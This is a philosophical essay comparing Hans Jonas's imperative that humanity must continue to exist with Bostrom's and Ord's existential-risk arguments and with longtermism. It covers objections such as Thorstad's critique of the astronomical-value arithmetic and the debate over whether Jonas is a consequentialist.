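# Hans Jonas compared with existential risk philosophy and longtermism

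## Hans Jonas's argument that humanity must continue to exist

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-born Jewish American philosopher who argued that modern technology had given humanity a new first duty, to ensure that human beings continue to exist. Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and other philosophers of existential risk later gave survival a similar priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying most of humanity's potential. Longtermists, who hold that making the distant future go better should be one of people's main moral concerns today, also gave survival a similar priority. Their arguments and those of the existential risk philosophers rely much more than Jonas's on consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong according to the value of their outcomes. Comparing these arguments with his helps show how far the case for survival depends on that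 view.

Jonas makes the argument most fully in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 as *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* and in English in 1984. He meant to ground the duty to ensure humanity's continued existence in metaphysics, the general theory of what exists, and not in religion. The book drew a strong response in Germany, where people were becoming aware of ecological and nuclear dangers. According to Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, the environmental movement made it a standard reference but read it selectively.

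### The short reach of earlier ethics

Jonas (1972) had already presented the book's opening argument in a Los Angeles lecture, *Technology and Responsibility*, which starts from a chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human cleverness. In the chorus, men plough the earth year after year and net the creatures of the sea without exhausting the land or the sea. As long as that was true, Jonas argues, ethics did not need to protect nature and could deal only with how people alive at the same time treated one another. Both "Love thy neighbor" and Kant's rule against using others merely as means assume that the person acting and the people affected are contemporaries. Nobody blamed a person for the remote, unintended results of a well-meant, well-performed act, and acting well required no scientific knowledge.

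Modern technology removes these conditions. Its effects spread across the planet, accumulate and are often irreversible, so each generation acts in a situation that earlier actions have already changed. The power to act also now exceeds the ability to predict, and Jonas makes admitting ignorance part of the new ethics. The largest change is that preserving humanity becomes an obligation. Every earlier obligation presupposed the presence of human beings in the world, which human action can now end.

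This history is sweeping, and a consequentialist could answer that a rule about outcomes never had a time limit, so technology only adds more outcomes to count. Jonas insists that the change is one of kind, and that applying old rules to new cases is not enough. But he works out the contrast in detail only for Kant, and says merely that one could make similar comparisons with the other historical theories.

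### The imperative and Kant's test

Jonas's new rule, the imperative of responsibility, requires people to act so that the effects "are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Genuine human life means life in which people keep the capacity for freedom and responsibility, so bare biological survival would not satisfy the rule. In its negative form, the rule forbids effects that are "destructive of the future possibility of such life". Jonas adds a simpler version, that people should not compromise the conditions for humanity's indefinite continuation on earth, and a more general one, that they should will the future wholeness of Man along with whatever else they choose. All four versions reappear in the 1979 book, in German extracts that *Hans Jonas* (Gabriel, 2018) reproduces.

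The wording deliberately echoes Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles they could will as universal laws. Kant's test is one of consistency: someone tempted to make a false promise imagines everybody making false promises and finds that the practice would destroy itself. Jonas points out that this test cannot rule out the end of humanity, because the idea that humanity will one day stop existing contains no contradiction. It is also not contradictory to sacrifice the existence of later generations for the happiness of people now, or the reverse. A rule about consistency within the series of generations cannot settle whether there should be a series at all.

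Jonas holds that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness persistently outweighs happiness, or immorality outweighs morality. This view is open to the objection that future lives could be terrible. It also separates him from anyone who values human survival for the happiness it will bring.

Jonas's imperative also differs from Kant's in whom it addresses. Kant addresses the individual, who imagines everyone making the same private choice without supposing that they actually will. Jonas addresses public policy, because only collective action has effects on the scale he has in mind, and he is concerned with actual effects. He requires an action to be consistent with the continued existence of human agents, whereas Kant required only that it be consistent with itself. Jonas's rule therefore depends on consequences, but it does not require the best ones. It is a condition every policy must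 meet, whatever else the policy achieves.

Logic alone does not prove Jonas's rule. He concedes that a person can, without contradiction, will the sacrifice of a future good for a present one, so he needs a further argument to show that such a person is wrong.

### From purposes in nature to a duty that humanity exist

Jonas begins by asking whether there *ought* to be something, a version of Leibniz's question of why there is something rather than nothing. To say that something ought to exist is to say that it has value, so Jonas needs an account that does not reduce value to what people happen to want, and he looks for one in purposes.

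Theis quotes a definition of purpose as that for the sake of which a thing exists or an action takes place. A hammer has a purpose only in the mind of whoever makes or uses it. A court of law is a harder case, since it works only if its members take up its purpose themselves. A cat lies in wait for a mouse in order to kill and eat it, but probably without a plan. A feeling of lack drives a pattern of behaviour already built into its body, and Jonas infers that purposes can operate without thought. He then argues that because our own purposes really do move our bodies, and we evolved from simpler nature by continuous steps, purpose or something like it must have been present in nature before there were minds. For Jonas, life, at least, is an end that nature pursues. An organism has to keep exchanging matter with its surroundings to go on existing.

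Theis finds the claim that living things pursue ends more acceptable than the claim that matter has a latent tendency towards ends, which Theis thinks makes no sense. Jonas leaves open how any such purposiveness fits with physical causes, but supposes that it works through them and not against them.

Jonas next moves from purpose to value. A creature with an end can reach it or miss it, so some things are good for it and others bad. This is only relative value, the kind that makes a sharp knife a good knife. Jonas then says that the capacity to have purposes at all is good in itself. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, quotes him calling it "infinitely superior to any purposelessness of being" and treating it as an axiom about being. Jonas offers some support for this by arguing that anyone who sets out to deny purpose has already adopted one. He also argues that only what exists can have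 value or disvalue, and that the mere possibility of value is already a value, which makes a world with things in it preferable to nothing.

A good of this kind ought to exist, but that obliges nobody to act until there is an agent who can respond. In the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility*, the philosopher Strachan Donnelley describes a change from "ought-to-be" to "ought-to-do", which happens when a valuable thing is vulnerable and within someone's power.

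As far as anyone knows, only human beings can take on such a task. Other animals pursue their own ends, but humans can recognise a claim that runs against their interests and act on it, or refuse and be at fault. Without humans there would therefore be no responsibility in the world. Jonas concludes that the possibility of responsibility is "of all objects of responsibility the first", so humanity must continue in order for there to be beings who can bear responsibility. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) places the quoted passage at the centre of his argument.

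This last step still depends on the axiom, although in later writings Jonas presented the step almost as if it stood alone. He argued that responsibility obliges those who have it to make sure that others will have it after them. But a lifeguard's duties to swimmers do not imply that there must always be lifeguards, even on a closed beach. Jonas's conclusion follows only if a world with responsible beings is better than one without them, and that claim rests on the axiom. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* raises the further doubt that Jonas never explains why other living things could not share the freedom he reserves for humans, and so risks a dogmatic humanism.

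### The idea of Man and the newborn child

Jonas says that our duty to the future is, strictly speaking, owed to the idea of Man, his term for what human beings essentially are. We owe it to this idea, rather than to any possible person, to ensure that there are people who embody it. He does not base the duty on the rights of future people because, he argues, people who do not exist have no claims, least of all a claim to be brought into existence. He also thinks rights belong to relations in which each side can do something for the other, and the unborn can do nothing for us. Nor does he base the duty on future people's happiness, which he considers too uncertain a notion to measure what is truly human.

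This means that our descendants' wishes cannot cancel what the duty requires. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review in the *Claremont Review of Books*, reports that if they had lost their dignity and vocation and did not mind, Jonas would consider their silence "the gravest accusation" against us. His reason is that we might have created the wishes that left them content. He had this danger in mind when he wrote about behaviour control and the genetic alteration of humans.

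Theis objects that Jonas never spells out his idea of what human beings essentially are, and that a politics guided by it could turn into ideology. Theis also suspects that the idea draws on the biblical belief that man is the image of God, which would be hard to reconcile with a purely philosophical argument. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* interprets the idea of Man more simply, as the idea of a being capable of responsibility. This makes the imperative clearer but less substantial, and Jonas's references to the wholeness of Man suggest that he wanted more.

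Jonas models the duty on a parent's care for a newborn. The infant cannot bargain or repay, and it will die if no one looks after it. The parents' responsibility does not come from an agreement, they cannot resign from it, and it covers the whole of the child's life until the child can take responsibility in turn. This fits the relation between the living and the unborn, who also depend on people they cannot repay.

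The newborn is an imperfect model for the duty to ensure that humanity continues, because a newborn already exists. Jonas grants that a child has no right to exist before it exists, so the duty to feed a child does not by itself imply a duty to ensure that there are children. He tries to connect the two by saying that humanity begins again with every birth, so having children also involves responsibility for humanity's continuation. This connects the duties without deriving one from the other, and Jonas still needs the idea of Man to justify the second.

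### Fear and the ban on wagers

The imperative requires people to preserve genuine human life but does not specify what threatens it. To identify the threats, Jonas proposes a heuristics of fear, in which people imagine a technology's worst outcome to learn what they must protect. He thinks that people recognise evils more readily than goods. In passages that Gabriel collects, he writes that we gain the concept of what we must protect only by foreseeing how humanity could be distorted. The method requires informed thought experiments about distant effects and a willingness to be moved by them, since people do not automatically fear for strangers in the remote future.

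Jonas therefore concludes that when forecasts conflict, decision-makers should give more weight to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss. Nobody can reliably calculate the long-range effects of technology, he argues, and an ethics of the future has to account for this uncertainty. He does not claim that the gloomy forecast is more likely to be true. He also thinks it unfair to mock alarmists when the disaster fails to arrive, because they gave the warning to prevent it. Theis agrees with the rule in principle but thinks that Jonas gives too little weight to the possible benefits of technical progress, and notes that politicians will still face experts who contradict one another.

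The strictest consequence of Jonas's argument is a ban on certain gambles. All action involves some risk, often to other people, but Jonas holds that the "existence or essence of man as a whole" must never become "a stake in the hazards of action" (English text as quoted in the *Claremont Review of Books*). Because the rule protects essence as much as existence, it also forbids gambles that could leave people alive but incapable of freedom and responsibility.

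Jonas allows an agent to stake everything that others have, for their own sake, but only to avert a supreme evil, not to gain a supreme good. This excludes the great ventures of technology, which in his view aim at steady improvement or, at their most ambitious, an earthly paradise, rather than at rescuing what exists or relieving what is unbearable. The exception covers only the interests of other people. It does not permit gambling with humanity in an emergency, because Jonas holds that humanity must never be staked.

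### Can an "ought" follow from an "is"?

The obvious objection to this argument is that facts about nature, including the existence of purposes, do not by themselves create duties. David Hume observed that no command follows from a description without some further assumption, and in 1903 G. E. Moore called the attempt to treat goodness as a natural property the "naturalistic fallacy". A tapeworm pursues its own survival as steadily as any other creature, but few people infer that they ought to help it.

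Jonas replies that the objection itself rests on a metaphysical assumption, that being is value-free. This assumption arose with modern science, but science has not proved it. If nature contains values, a full description of it already includes something about what ought to be. This is a fair point against anyone who treats the gap between "is" and "ought" as a neutral starting point. But it shows only that nature could contain values, and Jonas's argument requires that it actually does.

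Jonas returns to the newborn, who he says demands care from everyone around it merely by breathing: "Look and you know". *Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that some people might look and feel nothing, in which case the intuition is not universal. Jonas can answer this because he separates the validity of a duty from the feeling that moves people to fulfil it, so an indifferent parent would still have the duty. The harder problem is that a critic can agree that the baby should be cared for, but say that this conclusion depends on a moral premise, that one should care for helpless infants. If so, the example contains an "ought" from the start.

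Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, reaches much the same diagnosis. He argues that Jonas's reasoning is normative throughout, at the risk of tautology, so Jonas does not slide by accident from the descriptive to the normative. Jonas partly admits this in a footnote that Theis quotes, where he concedes that his axiom has something of an *ad hominem* argument about it, since it exploits a spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible alternatives. He also remarks that without religion one may be unable to justify a duty to what does not yet exist. Theis concludes that Jonas postulates rather than proves that being is superior to non-being.

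That seems right, and it limits whom the argument can persuade. Jonas gives readers who already believe that a world with purposes and responsible beings is better than an empty one a careful account of what follows from that belief. But he cannot point to a logical mistake made by someone who would calmly let humanity end. In his memoirs, he attributed the book's enormous success to a widespread feeling that things could go badly wrong for humanity, rather than to the book's philosophical foundations.

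## How Bostrom, Ord and the longtermists argue for preventing extinction

Jonas argued from a duty to ensure that there are always beings who can bear responsibility. The best-known recent arguments start instead from how much value the future could hold. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, supplied their central concept, existential risk, and their most famous calculation. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, later gave several reasons for preventing extinction that do not depend on that calculation.

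### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A ten-year tyranny or a world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four classes. Humanity could die out before it reaches technological maturity, his term for a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible. It could survive but never reach maturity, even if people lived comfortably at roughly today's level. It could reach maturity in a hopelessly flawed way, for example if machines without consciousness replaced conscious beings. Or it could reach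 maturity without such flaws but later ruin its prospects. Extinction at the heat death of the universe, after humanity had realised much of its potential, would not be an existential catastrophe.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) names three ways of destroying humanity's long-term potential: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. Like Jonas, Bostrom and Ord think bare survival is not enough.

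### The argument from astronomical value

Bostrom builds on a thought experiment that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing the last 1 per cent would end a history that had barely begun and could continue for a billion years.

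Bostrom puts numbers on this. Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That allows 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a hundred years each. Now suppose that someone lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. The gain is therefore:

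10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

"Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", a 2013 paper by Bostrom, estimates that at least 10 million billion people could live on Earth in the future. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would therefore save an expected 100 million lives, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. The effort will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives, but the tiny chance that it does matters a great deal because so many lives depend on it.

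These are Bostrom's most cautious figures. If people settle space and future minds run on computers, his lower bound rises to 10⁵² lives. He argues that even if this estimate had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. However, multiplying his figures gives 10³⁰ lives.

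Bostrom says that his calculation is simplified. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that their values add up, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Someone who sees nothing good in creating an extra happy person would drop almost all of the 10¹⁶ lives from the sum. Bostrom's example also assumes that avoiding extinction would secure the whole billion years, and this assumption matters a great deal.

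Very small probabilities cause another difficulty. A reviewer of Ord's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a choice between certainly saving 100 people and taking a one-in-a-billion chance of preserving humanity's potential. If that potential is worth more than a billion times as much as the 100 lives, maximising expected value means letting the 100 people die. Many readers will find this absurd, but the reviewer points out that avoiding the conclusion means giving up some other principle that looks harmless. Bostrom himself lists extremely small chances among the unresolved problems for theories that add up value.

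Because the possible loss is so large, Bostrom proposes a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He recommends it only as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, since there are other moral ends. Maximin, by contrast, is the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction always remains, so the worst case is always that humanity is about to end, and following maximin would mean simply enjoying the time left.

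### Reasons that do not depend on utilitarianism

Critics often treat this whole school as utilitarian, meaning that its members think people should always produce the greatest total well-being. A much-quoted line of Bostrom's encourages this reading, although it describes only what standard utilitarians should conclude. He wrote in 2003 that for them, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, keeps this restriction when it quotes him. Bostrom added that for utilitarians who care only about people who exist now or will exist anyway, reducing the risk could be very important without overriding everything else.

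In his 2013 paper, Bostrom also gives reasons from outside utilitarianism. One comes from the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought people owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a vast shared project, which includes the search for knowledge and the hope for a more just society. Bostrom suggests that people may also have a duty as custodians to pass on what their ancestors left them. He adds that anyone who is sure genocide is wrong has reason to think that killing everyone is wrong too. He makes these points briefly, and none of them shows that preventing extinction should come before nearly everything else, a claim that rests on the arithmetic.

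Ord discusses the other reasons at greater length. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about *The Precipice* (2020), he says that the long-term future is what moves him most, but that arguments from enormous numbers always seemed to him "a bit like a trick". He compares them to a proof that zero equals one, which a listener disbelieves even without finding the faulty step. He therefore wants to show that people with quite different moral views have reason to prevent an existential catastrophe.

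The most obvious reason to prevent extinction is that a catastrophe would probably kill the people alive at the time or wreck their lives. Ord's argument about the future includes the good lives people could live, as well as beauty and human achievement. His argument about the past starts from Edmund Burke's idea of a partnership between generations. Ord says that without inherited knowledge, no one could make even a crude iron shovel. People cannot give the dead anything in return for this inheritance, so they may have a duty to pass it on. A generation that let humanity end would be the first of about 10,000 to fail in that duty.

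Ord also applies the idea of virtue to humanity as a whole. A typical species lasts about a million years, and *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so humanity is something like an adolescent. Ord compares governments that look no further than the next couple of elections to a teenager who thinks only about the next eight hours and puts the rest of life at risk. He thinks humanity is similarly reckless and impatient. His last reason is that humans may be the only intelligent life in the universe, in which case their extinction would destroy something that exists nowhere else.

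Ord gives a variety of reasons for preventing extinction, but some moral views may still not support it. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that many people accept an asymmetry in which creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy one is not good. On that view, a peaceful extinction could be better than survival, because some future people would be miserable and the happiness of others could not make up for it. Ord replies that this view might be wrong, so humanity should keep its options open, and later generations could still choose extinction if they became convinced of the view. The reviewer answers that survival can close off options too, since people might become trapped in a terrible future they could not escape even by dying out. More moral views therefore support preventing a permanent dystopia than support preventing extinction.

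In a review of *The Precipice*, Sand (2021) questions the idea of humanity's potential. A person who dies young loses a future they wanted, but humanity as a whole has no wishes, and its potential includes horrors as well as good. In his interview, Ord defines humanity's potential as the value of the best futures it could realistically reach. This partly answers Sand by excluding the horrors, but it doesn't specify which futures are best. Ord leaves that question to a "Long Reflection" after humanity has made itself safe. Sand thinks the question cannot wait, because whether survival is good depends on what kind of life survives.

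### Longtermism and its strong form

Longtermism is concerned with more than extinction. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a strong form of it, which *Beyond Existential Risk* summarises as the view that what matters most about today's most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future. This goes further than treating the long-term future as one key priority among others.

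Supporters can reach this view without starting from a moral theory such as utilitarianism. *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* starts from the conservation of natural resources, where most people agree that future generations matter and that it is better to benefit more of them. It then extends the same reasoning to the distant future. This argument still depends on how many people there could be. According to Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, all the recent defences of longtermism appeal in some way to the astronomical scale of the far future.

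### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the utilitarian assumptions for the sake of argument but disputes the arithmetic. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. *High risk, low reward* argues that a high risk usually lowers the value of prevention rather than raising it, because people who survive this century will then face the risks of the next.

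Thorstad starts with a simple model that he credits to Ord. In it, every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. With a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century, because humanity will probably not last long. With a risk of 0.1 per cent, it is worth nearly a thousand times as much.

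Suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and everything expected after it, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. Because *r* cancels out, halving a risk of 20 per cent is worth the same as halving a risk of 2 per cent. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only *v*, the value of one century of human life.

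That value is still enormous, but far from astronomical. On this model, lowering the risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might be worth more.

More optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. Thorstad considers a future that grows in value so quickly that the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as this one. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth almost 50,000 times as much as the present century if the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only 4.5 times as much if it is 20 per cent. He also calculates that lowering the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths of a century if all centuries are equally valuable and the risk is 20 per cent.

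Longtermists can reply that the danger will pass. Ord pictures humanity on a narrow ledge at a precipice, with a safer path beyond it. Bostrom gives some reasons to expect greater safety. Once people have self-sustaining colonies in space, a disaster on one planet cannot kill everyone. A technologically mature civilisation would also have fewer dangerous discoveries left to make and be better able to foresee trouble.

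If they are right, reducing risk now is worth much more. Suppose the risk stays at 20 per cent for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 per cent. By Thorstad's formula, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century in the simple model. If the later risk were lower still, the reduction would be worth much more.

Thorstad accepts that this is the best reply but argues that the evidence for such a fall is weak. Bostrom's reasons do not settle the matter, since colonies protect only against disasters that stay on one planet. The argument from astronomical value therefore needs both a dangerous present and a forecast that the distant future will be extremely safe. Jonas's imperative does not seem to need that forecast, because it does not depend on how long humanity is likely to last.

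### Is preventing catastrophe the only priority?

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that even strong longtermists should not follow maxipok. An action can improve the expected future either by making catastrophe less likely or by making the future better if no catastrophe happens. Someone who follows maxipok counts only the first kind of gain, so they can end up choosing an action that does more harm than good.

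The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical choice about world government, in which terrorists have weapons that create a 1 per cent chance of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce moral and cultural diversity, making the future 5 per cent less valuable. If a future without the government is worth 100, refusing it has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has a value of 95. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because a 5 per cent loss is not drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe.

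Bostrom has a possible defence. He has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, with few in between. He has also suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually approach the best one. If so, a loss of 5 per cent would seldom be permanent, and getting past the catastrophe would be nearly all that mattered.

The Forethought paper argues that futures may not divide so neatly. A dictator with lasting power might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it. Different groups might also divide up the resources of space, with some using them well and others badly, so the future could end up with any share of its possible value. The paper also argues that people are reasonably likely to fix some values or institutions in place permanently this century, perhaps by using advanced AI to enforce them.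 Influencing those decisions could then rival preventing extinction in importance.

The example shows that maxipok can fail, but not how often, because its conclusion depends on the invented figures of 1 and 5 per cent. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's own version, which was only a rule of thumb, than to the claim that reducing existential risk should be the sole priority.

### Whether Jonas influenced them

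Some of these arguments resemble Jonas's. He thought humanity's power to act had outgrown its ability to predict, and Ord thinks it has outgrown humanity's wisdom. But in the Future of Life Institute interview, Ord says he took this contrast from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who developed it in the 1980s while working on nuclear winter.

Neither Bostrom's 2002 paper nor his 2013 paper includes Jonas in its reference list. The 2013 paper describes academic work on human extinction as rare, and its earliest example is from 1996. Histories of the idea also omit him. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's short account runs from the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, a 1955 warning about nuclear weapons, through Parfit. *Beyond Existential Risk* goes from fears of nuclear winter to Bostrom. Even Sand, who complains that Ord neglects the philosophy of technology, does not mention Jonas.

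Ideas can reach people who have never read the original author, so a missing citation does not rule out influence. But a resemblance is not proof of influence, because Jonas, Sagan and Parfit were all writing under the threat of nuclear war and could have reached similar worries independently.

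## Whether survival is a duty or a means to future value

Whether Jonas counts as a longtermist depends on what a longtermist must believe. Runge (2024), in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism as a Metaethical Route to Virtue-Ethical Longtermism*, counts him as one, "albeit a minimal and humanist one". Runge makes only this single remark, without a detailed reading of Jonas, but "minimal" and "humanist" describe how Jonas differs from most longtermists.

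Runge starts from MacAskill's definition of longtermism, the usual one, which implies that someone will be there to benefit but does not require people to make the future as good as possible. A magnificent monument that outlasted all life would not improve the future, because nobody would be left to appreciate it. Minimal longtermism therefore requires only substantial efforts to keep beings who can benefit in existence. There need not be many of them, and their lives need not contain more happiness than suffering. A group just large enough to last might be enough, even in harsh conditions, if its members could still take responsibility or live virtuously. Humanist longtermism adds that people should give priority to the survival of the human species' descendants.

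Jonas fits both descriptions. His imperative sets no target for population or happiness, and he ties responsibility to human beings.

### Survival as part of living well

Runge defends his own version of longtermism, which he says is closer in content to Jonas than to MacAskill. He bases it on virtue ethics, the approach that asks what character a person needs to live well. Following the philosopher Philippa Foot, he holds that a living thing can be good only as a member of its kind. An oak has good roots, for example, if they do what an oak's roots need to do. The standard comes from an idealised description of how members of the species live rather than from an average. The description of a frog's life includes growing up, even though most tadpoles die young.

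Runge argues that such a description cannot be correct if the species would die out by living up to it. If each pair of mute swans laid only one egg in a lifetime, the population would halve with every generation, so laying a single egg cannot be part of what makes a good swan. For most animals this requirement covers only the next generation, because they cannot affect later ones. Humans can affect the distant future and know that they can, so Runge extends the requirement to distant generations. He imagines Martians with an instinct to kill their grandchildren. They have children, but their way of life would still end the species, so the instinct must be a defect. A human society that knowingly used up what its remote descendants needed to survive would be defective in the same way.

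Like Jonas, Runge derives a duty to the future from facts about living things, and thinks the duty grows with human power and knowledge. But Jonas takes it as an axiom that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, and that a world containing it is better than nothingness. Runge thinks things are good only relative to a species, so he cannot say that one state of the world is simply better than another. He uses this point against consequentialists, but it seems to count against Jonas's axiom too.

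The difference affects why extinction would be bad. If greed ended humanity, Runge says, the ethical problem would be that many people must have been vicious or their societies dysfunctional. For Runge, caring about the survival of later generations matters because such care is a precondition of living a good life oneself. Extinction is therefore bad mainly as a symptom of vice or dysfunction. If an unstoppable asteroid killed everyone, Runge's account would apparently find nothing ethically wrong. Jonas would not blame anyone either, but he could still say that the world had lost something of supreme value.

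### A million people or a trillion

One could object that Jonas is a poor stand-in for longtermism, even a qualified form of it, because he does not try to maximise value. Many longtermists want future lives to be as good as possible, and those who hold a total view of value also want more of them. Jonas's imperative requires only that genuine human life can continue.

A hypothetical case shows why it matters whether survival is a duty or a means to future value. Suppose humanity could have either of two futures that last equally long. The small future always has a million people, and the large one always has a trillion. Everyone in both futures lives a genuine human life, and everyone is equally happy.

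Both futures satisfy Jonas's imperative, so it gives no reason to choose between them. On a total view, which adds up the well-being in all lives, the large future is a million times better. The small one would lack 99.9999 per cent of the value humanity could have had, which is almost as bad as extinction. The most important difference for Jonas is therefore between extinction and the small future, while on the total view it is between the small future and the large one.

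Jonas does not say why the number of people should not matter, but his argument suggests a reason. *The Foundation of the Imperative of Responsibility in Hans Jonas* (Toya, 2021) quotes his claim that the capacity for value is "the value of all values". The world either contains that capacity or does not, and a million people would preserve it as surely as a trillion would.

In this case Jonas disagrees with people who rely on astronomical value, but not with every longtermist. MacAskill's definition does not mention population, and Ord's argument that each generation should pass on what it inherited would apparently not favour the trillion either.

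It also makes the two traditions harder to merge. Moreta Reyes (2025), in *La última frontera de la filosofía*, treats Jonas and Parfit as complementary, with Jonas explaining why humanity must continue and Parfit explaining how to reason about it, impersonally and in terms of total value. But reasoning in terms of total value changes the obligation. People who secured the small future would fully satisfy Jonas's imperative while doing almost nothing of what the total view recommends. One could put securing survival first and increasing value second, but Moreta Reyes does not propose a ranking.

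### Is Jonas a consequentialist?

Jonas tells people to judge actions by their effects on humanity's future, which sounds like consequentialism. Two Brazilian philosophers differ on whether his ethics is consequentialist.

Dos Santos (2012), in *Responsabilidade e consequencialismo na ética de Hans Jonas*, argues that Jonas is not strictly a consequentialist. He draws on the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who includes concern for consequences and maximisation among the features of utilitarianism. Jonas shares the concern for consequences and extends it even to the unforeseen effects of effects. But he asks only that an action's effects be *compatible* with genuine human life, a condition that some harmful effects could also meet. According to dos Santos, Jonas locates an action's moral value in its principle, not in the end it aims at. Dos Santos also asks who would judge whether an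 action was compatible with genuine human life, and by what measure, and worries that the rule is too general to give definite guidance.

De Oliveira (2018), in *A responsabilidade como princípio ético*, thinks that Jonas's ethics is both based on principle and consequentialist. The command that there be a humanity is categorical, so it does not depend on what anyone wants. But people need more than the right intentions to obey it. Jonas makes it their first duty to foresee the harm their actions could do, so they must answer for probable results as well as for the rule they follow.

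Much of this disagreement is about what "consequentialist" means. If it meant anyone who considers consequences, almost every moral philosopher would be one. The question is harder under a stricter definition, on which the value of outcomes alone determines what is right. A consequentialist could rank all futures with genuine human life equally, and above all others, and would then often do exactly what Jonas's imperative requires.

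De Oliveira describes Jonas's theory as an ethics of value rather than of duty or virtue. This seems right about its foundation, since Jonas starts from the claim that being is better than nothing. But under the rule he builds on that claim, no amount of happiness for people alive now could compensate for ending humanity, whereas someone who maximises total happiness has to admit that a large enough amount would. The rule does not rest on self-interest either. In his 1972 lecture, Jonas asked whether people should protect nature only as one spares the goose that lays golden eggs, and answered that the survival of the species is "more than a prudential duty".

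### Valuing humanity for its own sake

People can care about humanity's survival without accepting either Jonas's metaphysics or the total view. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for ensuring that humanity lasts. One is that people should maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is the appropriate response. In roughly the same way, someone who values Welsh for its own sake wants people to go on speaking it, but need not think that doubling the number of speakers would double its value.

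This allows a person to want humanity to survive while accepting what philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, the belief that adding a happy person to the world is in itself neither good nor bad. John Broome objected that neutrality is "greedy" because it can cancel out harms. Suppose a policy slightly harms existing people and also leads to the birth of some happy people. A bad effect combined with a neutral one should be bad overall. But if neutrality means that a world with the extra people is neither better nor worse than one without them, nor exactly as good, the combination may no longer count as worse. Frick discusses the objection because it threatens the intuition of neutrality, which makes his second reason attractive.

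In the case of the two futures, Frick's second reason seems to put him nearer to Jonas than to the total view, since humanity survives either way. Samuel Scheffler gave another reason that does not depend on numbers. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagined people learning that they would live out their natural lives, but that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after their deaths. He thought much of what they were doing, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would come to seem pointless. People's own projects therefore give them a reason to want others to come after them.

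On one reading, Jonas's duty to ensure humanity's survival is firmer than the reasons Frick and Scheffler give for it. Other concerns can outweigh their reasons, and Scheffler's also depends on what living people happen to care about. Jonas's duty doesn't depend on anyone's attachments or on a forecast that future lives will be happy.

But calling a duty unconditional does not prove that it exists. Some interpreters of Jonas have tried to prove it by arguing that anyone who rejects the duty contradicts himself, since rejecting it is a purposeful act. Loewe (2020), in *El deber procreativo de Jonas y el problema de la no-identidad*, replies that denying a duty to have descendants is different from asserting a duty to have none. He also cites the philosopher Angelika Krebs's point that a person can value having purposes in her own life without thinking that the world must always contain them.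 Both replies seem correct, so Jonas's duty still depends on his axiom.

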